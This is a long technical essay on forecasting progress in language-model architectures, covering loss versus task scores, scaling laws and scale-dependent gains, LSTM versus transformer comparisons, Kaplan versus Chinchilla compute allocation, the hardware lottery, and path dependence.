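Loss can hide a serious weakness because it averages over every token. Suppose 2% of tokens can be predicted only by finding one particular earlier word. If a model can't do this and its loss is 3 units higher on each of those tokens, its average loss rises by 0.06. Sigmoid attention raised average loss by about that much, but the score on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, fell from 42% to almost nothing.

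Narang and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this. Across their models, the rank correlation between loss and task quality was 0.87 for language understanding, 0.80 for summarization and 0.69 for question answering. Loss was usually a good guide to task quality, but it was sometimes badly misleading. The transparent attention variant had a loss only 2% above the baseline's, but it scored 10.4 on summarization, compared with the baseline's 17.8.

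Sigmoid attention's loss was 0.058 higher than the baseline's, a gap nearly eight times the size of Softpick's improvement, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in saying that a ranking by loss would put it near the baseline. The losses were enough to show that it was worse, though not how much worse. But small differences in loss can't show which model is better. When the same baseline was trained on two makes of chip, its loss differed by 0.015, which is more than the gap between the baseline and either Softpick or QK-Norm.

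The 16-point average drop is also odd because it leaves the sigmoid model hardly better than chance, which is roughly 32% on these twelve tasks, even though its loss was close to normal. Nor does it match the results by task. Zhao and colleagues report that LAMBADA fell by about 42 points and the other eleven tasks by 3 to 8 points each, which makes an average drop of at most 11. For SSMax, which sharpens attention as texts get longer, they report drops of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every task but an average drop of 6.

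The way Zhao and colleagues built sigmoid attention may be part of the explanation. Sigmoid attention gives each earlier word a weight between 0 and 1 without fixing the total of the weights. To stop that total from growing with the length n of the text, *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) recommends subtracting log n from each score before computing the weights, which still allows a word with a very high score to get a weight near 1. Zhao and colleagues instead divided the finished weights by n. With texts of 1,024 tokens, this kept every weight below 0.1%, so a model that looked up a single word would receive a very faint signal unless other parameters grew to compensate.

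The division may also have distorted the evaluation. The models were trained only on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and many test questions are much shorter. If the code divides by the length of each question, the weights in a 100-token question would be about ten times as large as in training. Testing the same model with questions padded to 1,024 tokens would show whether this happened. Until someone runs that test, the result is poor evidence about sigmoid attention, though it is still a good reason to check task performance as well as loss.

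### Was it the recipe or the implementation?

Zhao and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for any change, so a failure might be due to the settings rather than the change itself. The usual settings were developed around the usual architecture, which gives the baseline an advantage. LayerScale, for example, initially multiplies each layer's output by 0.0001, and the shared schedule may not have given that multiplier enough time to grow during training. HybridNorm might work at 3 billion parameters with a lower learning rate.

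Narang and colleagues argue that tuning each change separately would bring back the original problem, because the winner might be whichever change was tuned the most. They add that a really useful change should work without delicate adjustment. Both arguments are reasonable for judging how easily other people could adopt a change, but weaker for judging what it could eventually do. Giving every model, including the baseline, the same tuning budget would test that potential more fairly, but it would take several times as much compute.

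A simpler possible explanation for several failures is that Zhao and colleagues tested something different from what was originally proposed. They say their AttnRes code matches the original formula line by line, but it divides the scores by √d, where d is the width of the network. The original formula, as restated in *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), has no such division. At a width of 2,048, dividing by √d makes the scores about 45 times smaller, so the model has to learn much larger parameters before it can favor one layer over another.

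SSMax seems to have had the opposite problem. Zhao and colleagues say its starting point nearly matches ordinary attention, but they compare a number that divides the scores (0.12) with one that multiplies them (0.125). As they describe it, SSMax starts with scores at least eight times as large as the baseline's. That alone might explain why it broke down at 3 billion parameters.

HyperConnections are the best test of the objection, because there is good evidence from other groups. An ordinary residual connection adds a layer's output to a single running signal. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, kept several copies of that signal and let the network learn how to mix them:

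x_{l+1} = B·x_l + C·F(A·x_l)

Here x_l holds the copies before layer l, A combines them into one input for the layer F, C distributes the output among the copies, and B mixes the copies with each other.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that HyperConnections help only in much larger models. They wrongly say that Zhu's group reported gains in a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the method in its model DeepSeek-V3. Zhu's group tested ordinary models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 7 billion. In the smallest model, the loss fell from 2.811 to 2.781 and the task average rose from 62.5% to 63.8%. Zhu's group kept the baseline's training configuration nearly unchanged, so the method didn't need a huge model or a special recipe. However, they trained on 500 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as Zhao and colleagues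 used.

The implementation is the more likely cause of the poor score in the Tencent study. Zhao and colleagues left out the matrices A and B and kept a running average of layer outputs instead, because their shared code gave them no access to a layer's input. Most of the improvement from HyperConnections comes from those matrices. When Zhu and colleagues kept them fixed during training, about 0.021 of the 0.030 improvement in loss disappeared. Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek found in *mHC* (2025) that B alone provided 0.022 of a 0.027 improvement. The Tencent score is therefore weak evidence about HyperConnections as published.

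*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with a compressed form of attention, a mixture of experts and ordinary residual connections rather than HyperConnections. A year later, Xie and colleagues added HyperConnections to test models based on V3, the largest with 27 billion parameters. That model beat its baseline on all eight benchmarks they report, but its loss jumped partway through training. HyperConnections don't limit how much each layer can amplify the signal. If each layer makes it 10% stronger, it is about 300 times as strong after 60 layers, and Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to 3,000 times.

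They fixed this by requiring B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1, so that B can mix the copies but not amplify them. Peak amplification fell to about 1.6. The 27-billion-parameter model still had a loss 0.021 below the baseline's, and training with four copies of the signal took 6.7% longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the constrained version as an upgrade over V3's conventional residual connections, and the larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters.

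A forecaster who relied on the Tencent score would probably have dismissed HyperConnections. Comparing the tested version with the original paper would have shown that the design had a real gain in small models and an unsolved stability problem, so it was still worth following.

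## Checking whether an improvement grows with computing power

A controlled comparison at one size can be accurate and still lead to a poor forecast, because a method's gain may depend on how much compute both sides use. Most researchers can afford only small experiments. If a gain is slight at that scale but grows with more compute, they will see only a marginal improvement, and only a group with a much larger budget can measure the larger gain. Conversely, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described many changes that look good in small models but not in large ones.

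### How a gain can depend on compute

A language model's loss falls fairly regularly as its developers spend more compute. A common scaling law is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

where C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss. A sets its level and the exponent a sets how fast it falls. With a = 0.08, ten times as much compute removes about 17% of it.

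Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of A·C^(−a), a new one has B·C^(−b), and E is the same for both. Let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches the old one at budget C:

B·C′^(−b) = A·C^(−a)

Solving for C′ gives (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

C / C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on C, so a test at any size gives the gain at every size. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute and is called scale-dependent.

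The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, with A = 18, a = 0.08, B = 40 and b = 0.10.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.86 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.654 | 0.634 | 1.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.216 | 0.159 | 21 |

A researcher who stopped at 10¹⁷ FLOP would conclude that the new method was slightly worse. At 10¹⁸ FLOP its loss is 0.02 lower, which is hardly more than the 0.015 difference in the Tencent baseline's loss between two makes of chip. At 10²⁴ FLOP it saves 95% of the compute. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second needs 17 minutes to perform 10¹⁸ operations and 32 years to perform 10²⁴.

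In the last row, the new method matches the old method's performance at 10²⁴ FLOP with 1/21 of the compute. The old method would need 46 times as much compute to match the new method's performance at 10²⁴ FLOP. The two ratios are equal only when the gain is constant, so forecasters who predict a scale-dependent gain have to state which method's budget they hold fixed.

### The transformer against the LSTM

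In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, later revised), Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, looked through the history of language models for improvements that grow with computing power. They trained three families of models on the same web text: single-layer LSTMs, "retro" transformers close to the 2017 design, and modern transformers. The modern transformers differed from the retro ones in their activation function, normalization, encoding of word order and learning-rate schedule. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. To set the learning rate, the researchers tried eight values at each of eleven widths for each family.

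They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to come within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5.

The second figure seems to rest partly on extrapolation. An LSTM needs close to 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach the stricter threshold according to the published fit, but the largest LSTM in the study, trained on 40 tokens per parameter, used about 10¹⁷.

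The four later improvements to the transformer made much less difference. Gundlach and colleagues removed them one at a time from a model with 3.6 million parameters. Normalizing before each operation instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87 times, a simpler form of normalization another 1.09, the newer encoding of word order 1.44, the activation function 1.17 and the schedule less than 1.05. Multiplying the individual gains gives a predicted gain of 3.55 for all four together, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

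They suggest that removing one part from a system built around it does extra damage, which makes the part look more valuable than it was when it was added. That is plausible, but the size of the shortfall depends on how they measure the combined gain. They first used fitted scaling laws. When they used individual training curves instead, they got 2.7 for the four improvements, only about a quarter below the predicted 3.55. With either method, a forecaster who multiplies the gains claimed in a year's papers will get too large a total.

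To reconstruct progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their fits to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the compute of a notable model that year, and added a factor of 2 from the literature for the mixture of experts. The total gain over the LSTM was 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the first two account for 88% of the gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress might have been only about 20-fold.

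The 2023 figures hold the transformer's budget fixed. If the LSTM's budget is fixed at the same level instead, the published exponents give a combined gain of about 230 for the two scale-dependent changes, while Gundlach and colleagues report 1,309.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The factor of 3.7 has nothing to do with architecture. A developer with a fixed training budget must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in training compute, C, into the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, and they trained their model Chinchilla on that basis.

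The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues give for the two policies lead to these choices:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan: parameters and tokens | Chinchilla: parameters and tokens | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion, 6.2 billion | 0.23 billion, 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion, 22 billion | 1.8 billion, 91 billion | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 222 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |

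At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two policies give nearly the same model size, so nobody could have found the mistake by comparing them at that scale. At 10²³ FLOP the older policy produces a model that is fifteen times too large and trained on far too little data. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's models, parameters his team left out of the count, and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training. Kaplan's team fitted its power laws carefully, but extrapolating from them still misled people with much larger compute budgets.

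The calculation assumes that Hoffmann's formula is correct and that developers followed Kaplan's advice until 2022. For many models, outsiders don't know how the developers chose the size. The factor of 3.7 is therefore a better estimate of how much the correction could help than of how much it did help.

### How far to trust the result

The weakest part of the study is how far its conclusion goes beyond its experiments. The LSTM runs end near 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the trend to about 100,000 times as much compute, which Epoch AI criticized as heroic extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by 25% while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. The estimated total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860 in these tests. An earlier version of the paper had put it at 6,930. The share due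 to the two scale-dependent changes varied much less, and they accounted for most of the gain in every variant.

The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so in the widest version, which has 384 units, the table that stores a vector for every token holds 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters. The transformers gained layers as they grew wider, but the LSTM always had one, and most of its added parameters went into the vocabulary table. This could explain part of its lower exponent. However, a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size the researchers tried. They concede that hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning to scale transformers.

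Using training texts only 128 tokens long probably also favoured the LSTM. Kaplan's team had found in 2020 that LSTMs predict the first words of a passage about as well as transformers do but fall behind later in it.

Earlier studies had found almost no difference in exponents. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on successively larger portions of a dataset. On text, LSTMs and another kind of recurrent network had almost identical exponents, about 0.066. On speech, models with and without attention both had an exponent of 0.299. They concluded that better architectures lower the error without changing how fast it falls as data grows, so researchers should be able to compare architectures on small datasets. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that replacing part of a translation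 transformer with an LSTM barely affected the exponent.

These results conflict less with Gundlach's than they seem to. They describe how loss falls with more data, not with more compute, and none of them compares a pure LSTM with a pure transformer on ordinary text. Hestness's language models were all recurrent, and Bansal's hybrid kept part of the transformer. Droppo and Elibol compared the two architectures on speech in 2021 and found that the transformer's loss fell faster. A forecaster who relied on Hestness's rule in 2018 would have applied it to a kind of change that Hestness's team had not tested.

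Recurrence itself does not seem to prevent an architecture from scaling. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that allows parallel training. Across 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, the xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute. The group includes Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of the LSTM, and it trained both architectures with a recipe derived from its own earlier xLSTM. The transformer was a plain design from 2023, and the comparison covers loss but no downstream tasks. Even so, it covers far more of the relevant range than Gundlach's experiments do. A 2017 forecast that "recurrent networks will not scale" would have been right about the LSTM but probably wrong about recurrent networks in general.

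There is fairly good evidence that the transformer's advantage over the standard LSTM grew with compute, but the figure of 352 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Rankings that reverse

In image recognition, the transformer's advantage depended on the amount of training data. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into square patches and gave them to an almost unmodified transformer as if they were words. When they trained this Vision Transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million pictures the two performed about equally, and with about 300 million the transformer did better and took substantially less compute to train.

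A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, while a transformer has to learn this from examples. The assumption helps a great deal when there are few examples but can become a restriction when there are many. The amount of data a transformer needs to overtake a convolutional network also depends on how it is trained. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook had trained competitive Vision Transformers on ImageNet alone, mainly by heavily altering the training images and having the transformer learn from an existing network.

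In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues followed up the 2021 Google audit by training more than 100 models, covering ten architectures at several sizes. The table gives scores for five of the architectures on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The plain transformer's sizes range from 60 million to 2.9 billion parameters.

| Architecture | Small | Base | Large | XL |
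|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Transformer with gated units | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| ALBERT | 62.0 | 57.2 | 54.1 | – |
| Performer | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, was ahead at the smallest sizes but behind from the base size upwards. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, got worse as it grew. The Performer, an early form of linear attention, hardly improved. The pretraining loss of the MLP-Mixer, which uses no attention in the part that reads the input, fell steadily, but its SuperGLUE score dropped from 58.1 at the base size to 47.8 at the large size.

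Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each architecture's results and found that the plain transformer improved most steeply. They advised caution about using a design that drastically changes attention in an expensive training run. That was good advice about the Performer, but it would have been a poor guide to linear attention in general, which Alibaba later used in three quarters of the layers of Qwen3-Next.

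Their slopes would also have misled someone judging gated units. The gated version had a slightly flatter line than the plain one but the best score at the largest size, and gated units are now standard. Its dip at the large size looks like a bad run, and with only four or five sizes per architecture, one bad run can tilt the line. If two architectures swap rank once in such a table, that is weak evidence unless the researchers repeated the runs on both sides of the swap.

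### Who could have seen which gains

Inventing a method can take far less compute than finding out how well it scales. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single H100, a widely used AI chip of 2023, could repeat that work in about 11 hours at its rated speed. Someone limited to the training compute of GPT-2, or to eight H100s, could have developed half of the innovations.

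Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so the cost rose quickly. DeepSeek's compressed form of attention, from 2024, took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 4,000 times as much as the transformer.

Barnett counted only published experiments. His totals leave out failed attempts and, in many cases, later work that tested whether a method still helped in large models. A low total therefore shows that people could develop the method with little computing power, but not that they could have learned its full value with so little.

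In 2017, a university group with one good machine could have seen that the transformer beat the LSTM. By Gundlach's fits, the gain was already 7.9-fold in tiny models and about 77-fold at the compute researchers typically used that year. The second figure is well above Ho and colleagues' estimate from published models. Nobody could have measured the gain at 10²² FLOP, because nobody was training language models with that much compute. There was no evidence in 2017 that the gain grew with compute, but a group could have produced it by training a series of small models and seeing the gap widen. Hestness's team published a suitable method six months after the transformer paper, though for language they had applied it only to recurrent networks.

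Outsiders had much less chance to check this in the other two cases. Correcting Kaplan's advice required runs at 10²¹ FLOP or more, where the gain begins to show, and Barnett estimates that the whole Chinchilla study used about 10²³ FLOP. In 2020 only a few companies could have paid for that. The Vision Transformer's clearest win depended on JFT, a collection of about 300 million labelled pictures that Google kept private. An outsider who tested the idea on ImageNet and rejected it would have reasoned well from the available data.

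Gains of this kind should become easier to find as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a world where nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. A badly implemented transformer might then beat the LSTM 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, which would still be hard to overlook. If that is right, a dormant idea deserves another look each time researchers can afford about ten times more compute. This is more an argument than a finding, because both the 100-fold and 1,000-fold figures are extrapolations.

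Forethought also questions Gundlach's constant factor of 2 for mixture of experts. It cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates can't both be right, because a gain that grows with compute would be smaller at 10²⁰ FLOP than at 10²².

Small experiments can also overlook a method whose main benefit is making large runs possible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and the newer data cut it by a factor of 12. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered less, because much of that work prevents large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and small runs seldom have those problems. They also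 suspect that carefully filtering text helps small models more than large ones, in which case the data gain would shrink with scale.

### A procedure

A forecaster who can run experiments, or who is judging someone else's, can test for a scale-dependent gain as follows.

1. Use at least five budgets, evenly spaced by ratio, with the largest at least 100 times the smallest. Patel and Han used five from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. A range of 1,000 or more is better. Two sizes are too few, because one unlucky baseline run can look like a growing gain, as it may have in the Tencent study.

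2. At each budget, train several model sizes, giving each as many tokens as the budget allows, and use the best. Beck and colleagues fitted a curve through such runs and took its lowest point. Without this step, a badly chosen balance between size and data can pass for a property of the architecture.

3. Tune the learning rate for both methods at several sizes, with equal effort.

4. Run at least three seeds of each method, above all at the smallest and largest budgets, which do most to determine the slope. Small errors in loss become large errors in the gain. In the invented example above, an error of 0.01 in the new method's loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP changes the gain by about 17%.

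5. Fit the scaling law to both methods with the same irreducible loss, then repeat with other plausible values of it. Calculate the gain at each budget and plot its logarithm against the logarithm of compute. A flat line means a constant gain. If the uncertainty in the slope includes zero, the data do not show that the gain depends on scale.

6. Leave the largest budget out of the fit and predict its result. If the prediction fails within the tested range, there is little reason to trust the line beyond it.

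7. Run downstream evaluations at every size. Patel and Han found one recipe ahead of GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets and behind it at the largest. They suspected noise in the benchmark, since the same recipe still had the better loss on one of the text collections.

The uncertainty in the slope determines how far the line can usefully extend. If the slope is off by 0.1, the predicted gain is off by a factor of 1.6 after a 100-fold extrapolation and 3.2 after a 100,000-fold one. These factors reflect only errors in the fit, so the prediction could be further off if the line bends or the model no longer trains properly at larger scale, as happened with HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters.

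An extrapolation is especially doubtful if the predicted crossing lies outside the tested range, if most of the small models' parameters are in the vocabulary table, or if the largest runs already fall short of the line. Hestness and colleagues treated such a shortfall as a sign of poor settings, and usually closed much of the gap with larger batches and learning rates. A forecaster should ask for a retuned run before concluding that a method has stopped scaling. If that isn't possible, the forecast should give a wide range for the gain at full size and put some probability on a gain below 1.

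## Checking the fit with hardware, software and existing investment

Scaling laws usually measure training compute in operations, but developers pay for chip time. Two architectures that need the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time to train, so developers may adopt or reject a design for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. They may also reject it because they have years of software, tuned settings and staff experience built around its rival.

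### The same arithmetic in a different order

Take a text of n tokens, each represented by d numbers. At every token, an LSTM layer multiplies a vector by eight d-by-d matrices, four for the new token and four for what the network remembers of earlier ones. An attention layer needs only four such matrices per token, but it also compares every token with every other and mixes the results. The multiplications add up to

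LSTM layer: 8·n·d²

attention layer: 4·n·d² + 2·n²·d

With d = 512, the two layers need exactly the same arithmetic for a text of 1,024 tokens.

| Length of text | LSTM multiplications | Attention multiplications | LSTM steps in sequence | Attention steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 0.27 billion | 0.15 billion | 128 | about 5 |
| 1,024 tokens | 2.15 billion | 2.15 billion | 1,024 | about 5 |
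| 8,192 tokens | 17 billion | 77 billion | 8,192 | about 5 |

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) makes the same comparison without the constant factors. The small network after each attention layer adds 8·n·d² multiplications, so a complete transformer layer does more arithmetic than an LSTM layer of the same width at every sequence length. Its speed advantage comes from the quantities in the last two columns.

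A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of arithmetic units and works fastest on large matrix products that use all of them at once. A transformer mostly computes such products. An LSTM can process the new tokens in advance, but it must finish each step before it can apply the four matrices that act on its memory in the next. That leaves 1,024 small products of about a million multiplications each. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could compute one of them in two billionths of a second, but fetching the matrix for it from an H100's main memory takes roughly 300 times as long.

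Noam Shazeer describes this problem in The Batch's *AI Transformed*, an interview about how he came to work on the transformer. He says that moving data takes modern hardware much longer than doing arithmetic, so when it multiplies one vector by a matrix, it spends 99% of the time reading the matrix. Processing many texts together lets each read serve all of them, but their intermediate results then fill the memory and limit the size of the model. A transformer can use each parameter it fetches for all 1,024 tokens of a single text.

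The translation results of 2017 partly reflect this advantage. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their smaller model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, a seventh of the figure for Google's recurrent system. Their model scored 27.3 BLEU, compared with 24.6 for Google's. They calculated FLOP from training time and chip speed, so an architecture that left chips idle would appear to use more operations than it did. Gundlach's comparison of the two architectures counts actual operations, so it leaves out this further handicap of the LSTM.

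The advantage applies to training and to reading a prompt. When a transformer writes, it produces one token at a time, as a recurrent network does, and it has to store two vectors per layer for every earlier token. With 48 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 79 gigabytes, about the whole memory of an H100. Current models compress this store, but it still grows with the text, while a recurrent network's memory has a fixed size. Recurrent designs should therefore become more attractive as developers use a larger share of their computing to run models, even if the accuracy of these designs stays the same.

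### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic training method and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to them, and for two decades many people took the poor results as evidence against the idea. Software was also an obstacle, because popular languages such as LISP and Prolog suited the rival approach of programming with symbols and logical rules.

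GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games, quickly changed this. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with about a billion parameters on 16,000 processor cores. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of that size on three machines with GPUs.

Hooker also discusses capsule networks, whose routing runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips built for matrix products. This is a weaker example because the routing turned out to harm robustness, so faster chips might only have helped researchers find the problem sooner. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model what would have happened if someone had built hardware for a different idea.

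The year before, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had drawn a different conclusion from the history of the field in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. But as computation gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones, in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

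Hooker and Sutton agree that computation strongly affects which ideas succeed, and that many researchers misjudge ideas by testing them with too little of it, but they disagree about what success shows. Sutton thinks the methods that win are those that can use whatever computation becomes available, so he treats winning as a sign of merit. Hooker argues that computation becomes cheap only in particular forms, so an idea that needs a different form may lose even if it would have been better on machines designed for it. Sutton's chess example also fits Hooker's argument, because he says the winning search program had special hardware.

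The bitter lesson is a useful warning about designs like capsules, which build in an idea of how people see objects. It doesn't help in choosing between an LSTM and a transformer, since both are general learning methods. It also gives no way to predict how long built-in knowledge will stay useful. Convolution, for example, builds in an assumption about images, yet it dominated computer vision for most of a decade. Sutton selected cases in which the general method had already won, and he did not count how often built-in knowledge was still useful ten years later.

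One way to test Hooker's explanation is to give the losing idea better tools. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, did something close to this at Apple. They treated the LSTM's 1,024 steps as 1,024 equations to solve together:

h₁ = f(h₀, x₁), h₂ = f(h₁, x₂), …, h₁₀₂₄ = f(h₁₀₂₃, x₁₀₂₄)

Here h is the network's memory, x is the input, and f is one step of the network. The method guesses every h at once, replaces f with a straight-line approximation around each guess, and solves the simpler equations to get better guesses. The approximate steps can be combined in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, so each solution takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024. Three repetitions were enough for the networks tested. This made training up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step version. The adapted LSTMs and similar recurrent networks reached 7 billion parameters and predicted text about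 as well as transformers of that size.

This is fairly good evidence that the standard LSTM suffered from its poor fit with GPUs, but it does not show that the old LSTM was as good as the transformer. In the original design, the number of operations needed to combine two steps would grow with the cube of the memory's size, which is far too many. Danieli and colleagues therefore changed the design to suit the hardware by restricting how the parts of the memory act on one another, much as state-space models do. Their modified LSTM matched the transformer without beating it, so a company with working transformer software has little reason to switch.

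"Lottery" is a slightly misleading word for the transformer's success, because its designers took hardware into account. Two forms of attention were in common use in 2017, and they needed about the same amount of arithmetic. Vaswani and colleagues chose the one that runs as a matrix product, because existing code made it much faster. It did worse when the vectors were long, so they added a division that corrected this. Shazeer told The Batch that in his first years in deep learning he wasted a lot of time on ideas that could never work because they were computationally inefficient.

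A poor fit will slow an architecture's adoption over the next year or two whether Hooker or Sutton is right about the past. Their disagreement matters for longer forecasts, since an architecture that lost only because of the hardware could recover when the hardware or software changes.

### How an early lead grows

An established architecture benefits from the work of earlier adopters as well as from chips. Each group that adopts it may fix bugs, publish good settings, write faster code and train people who later work elsewhere, so the next group gets more out of it than the last one did. Economists call this increasing returns. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) worked out how it affects competition between two new technologies. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals turned the paper down over six years before one published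 it in 1989.

In the model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order and each picks technology A or B for good. Half of them are of type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are of type S, who prefer B. What each choice is worth also depends on how many people have already made it:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

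Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, and r and s are the benefits that each earlier adopter adds for R-types and S-types. Suppose R-types prefer A by 2 units, S-types prefer B by 1 unit, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. At first everyone follows their own preference, and the lead moves up and down at random. Once A is more than 10 adopters ahead, S-types choose it too, so everyone adopts A from then on. B has to get more than 20 ahead before R-types choose it. A therefore wins about two times in three, and on average the outcome is fixed after a little over 200 adopters.

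Even someone who knew every preference in this market could say at the start only that A had about a two-thirds chance of winning. The worse technology can also win. Suppose everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 9, but each adopter of A adds 0.01 to its value, while each adopter of B would add 0.1. Everyone chooses A. After 100 adopters, A is worth 11, but B would have been worth 19 if they had chosen it instead.

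FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, shows how such improvements accumulate. Ordinary attention code writes a full table of scores comparing tokens to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, then writes the weights and reads them again. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip. It keeps a running total for each token and rescales it as new blocks arrive, so it never stores the whole table. The result is the same apart from rounding. In a test on GPT-2's attention layers, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion) but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and ran in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

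The new code made it much harder for rivals to compete with the transformer, even though the architecture hadn't changed. A replacement for attention that ran twice as fast as the old code would have been nearly three times slower than the new code. Dao's second version, in 2023, was about twice as fast again. That much effort was worthwhile largely because so many people used attention. But Dao and Albert Gu also used similar techniques in 2023 to make a rival architecture, the state-space model Mamba, run well on GPUs.

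Chip makers also design for their largest customers. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog by specialists in chip design, modern chips do best on large matrix products and the few other operations that commercial neural networks need, so unusual ideas are unlikely to succeed. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says that this specialization can speed up research on mainstream ideas, but that chips built for transformers could sideline alternatives such as text diffusion. That example is doubtful, because text diffusion models usually contain a transformer.

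Other economists think that harmful lock-in is rare. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, Margolis and Liebowitz distinguish three senses in which history determines the outcome. They accept that two are common, including cases where a reasonable choice turns out badly because of something nobody could have known. The third is an avoidable mistake that the market cannot correct. They argue that this requires implausible assumptions, because someone who knows of a better technology can usually make money by helping people switch.

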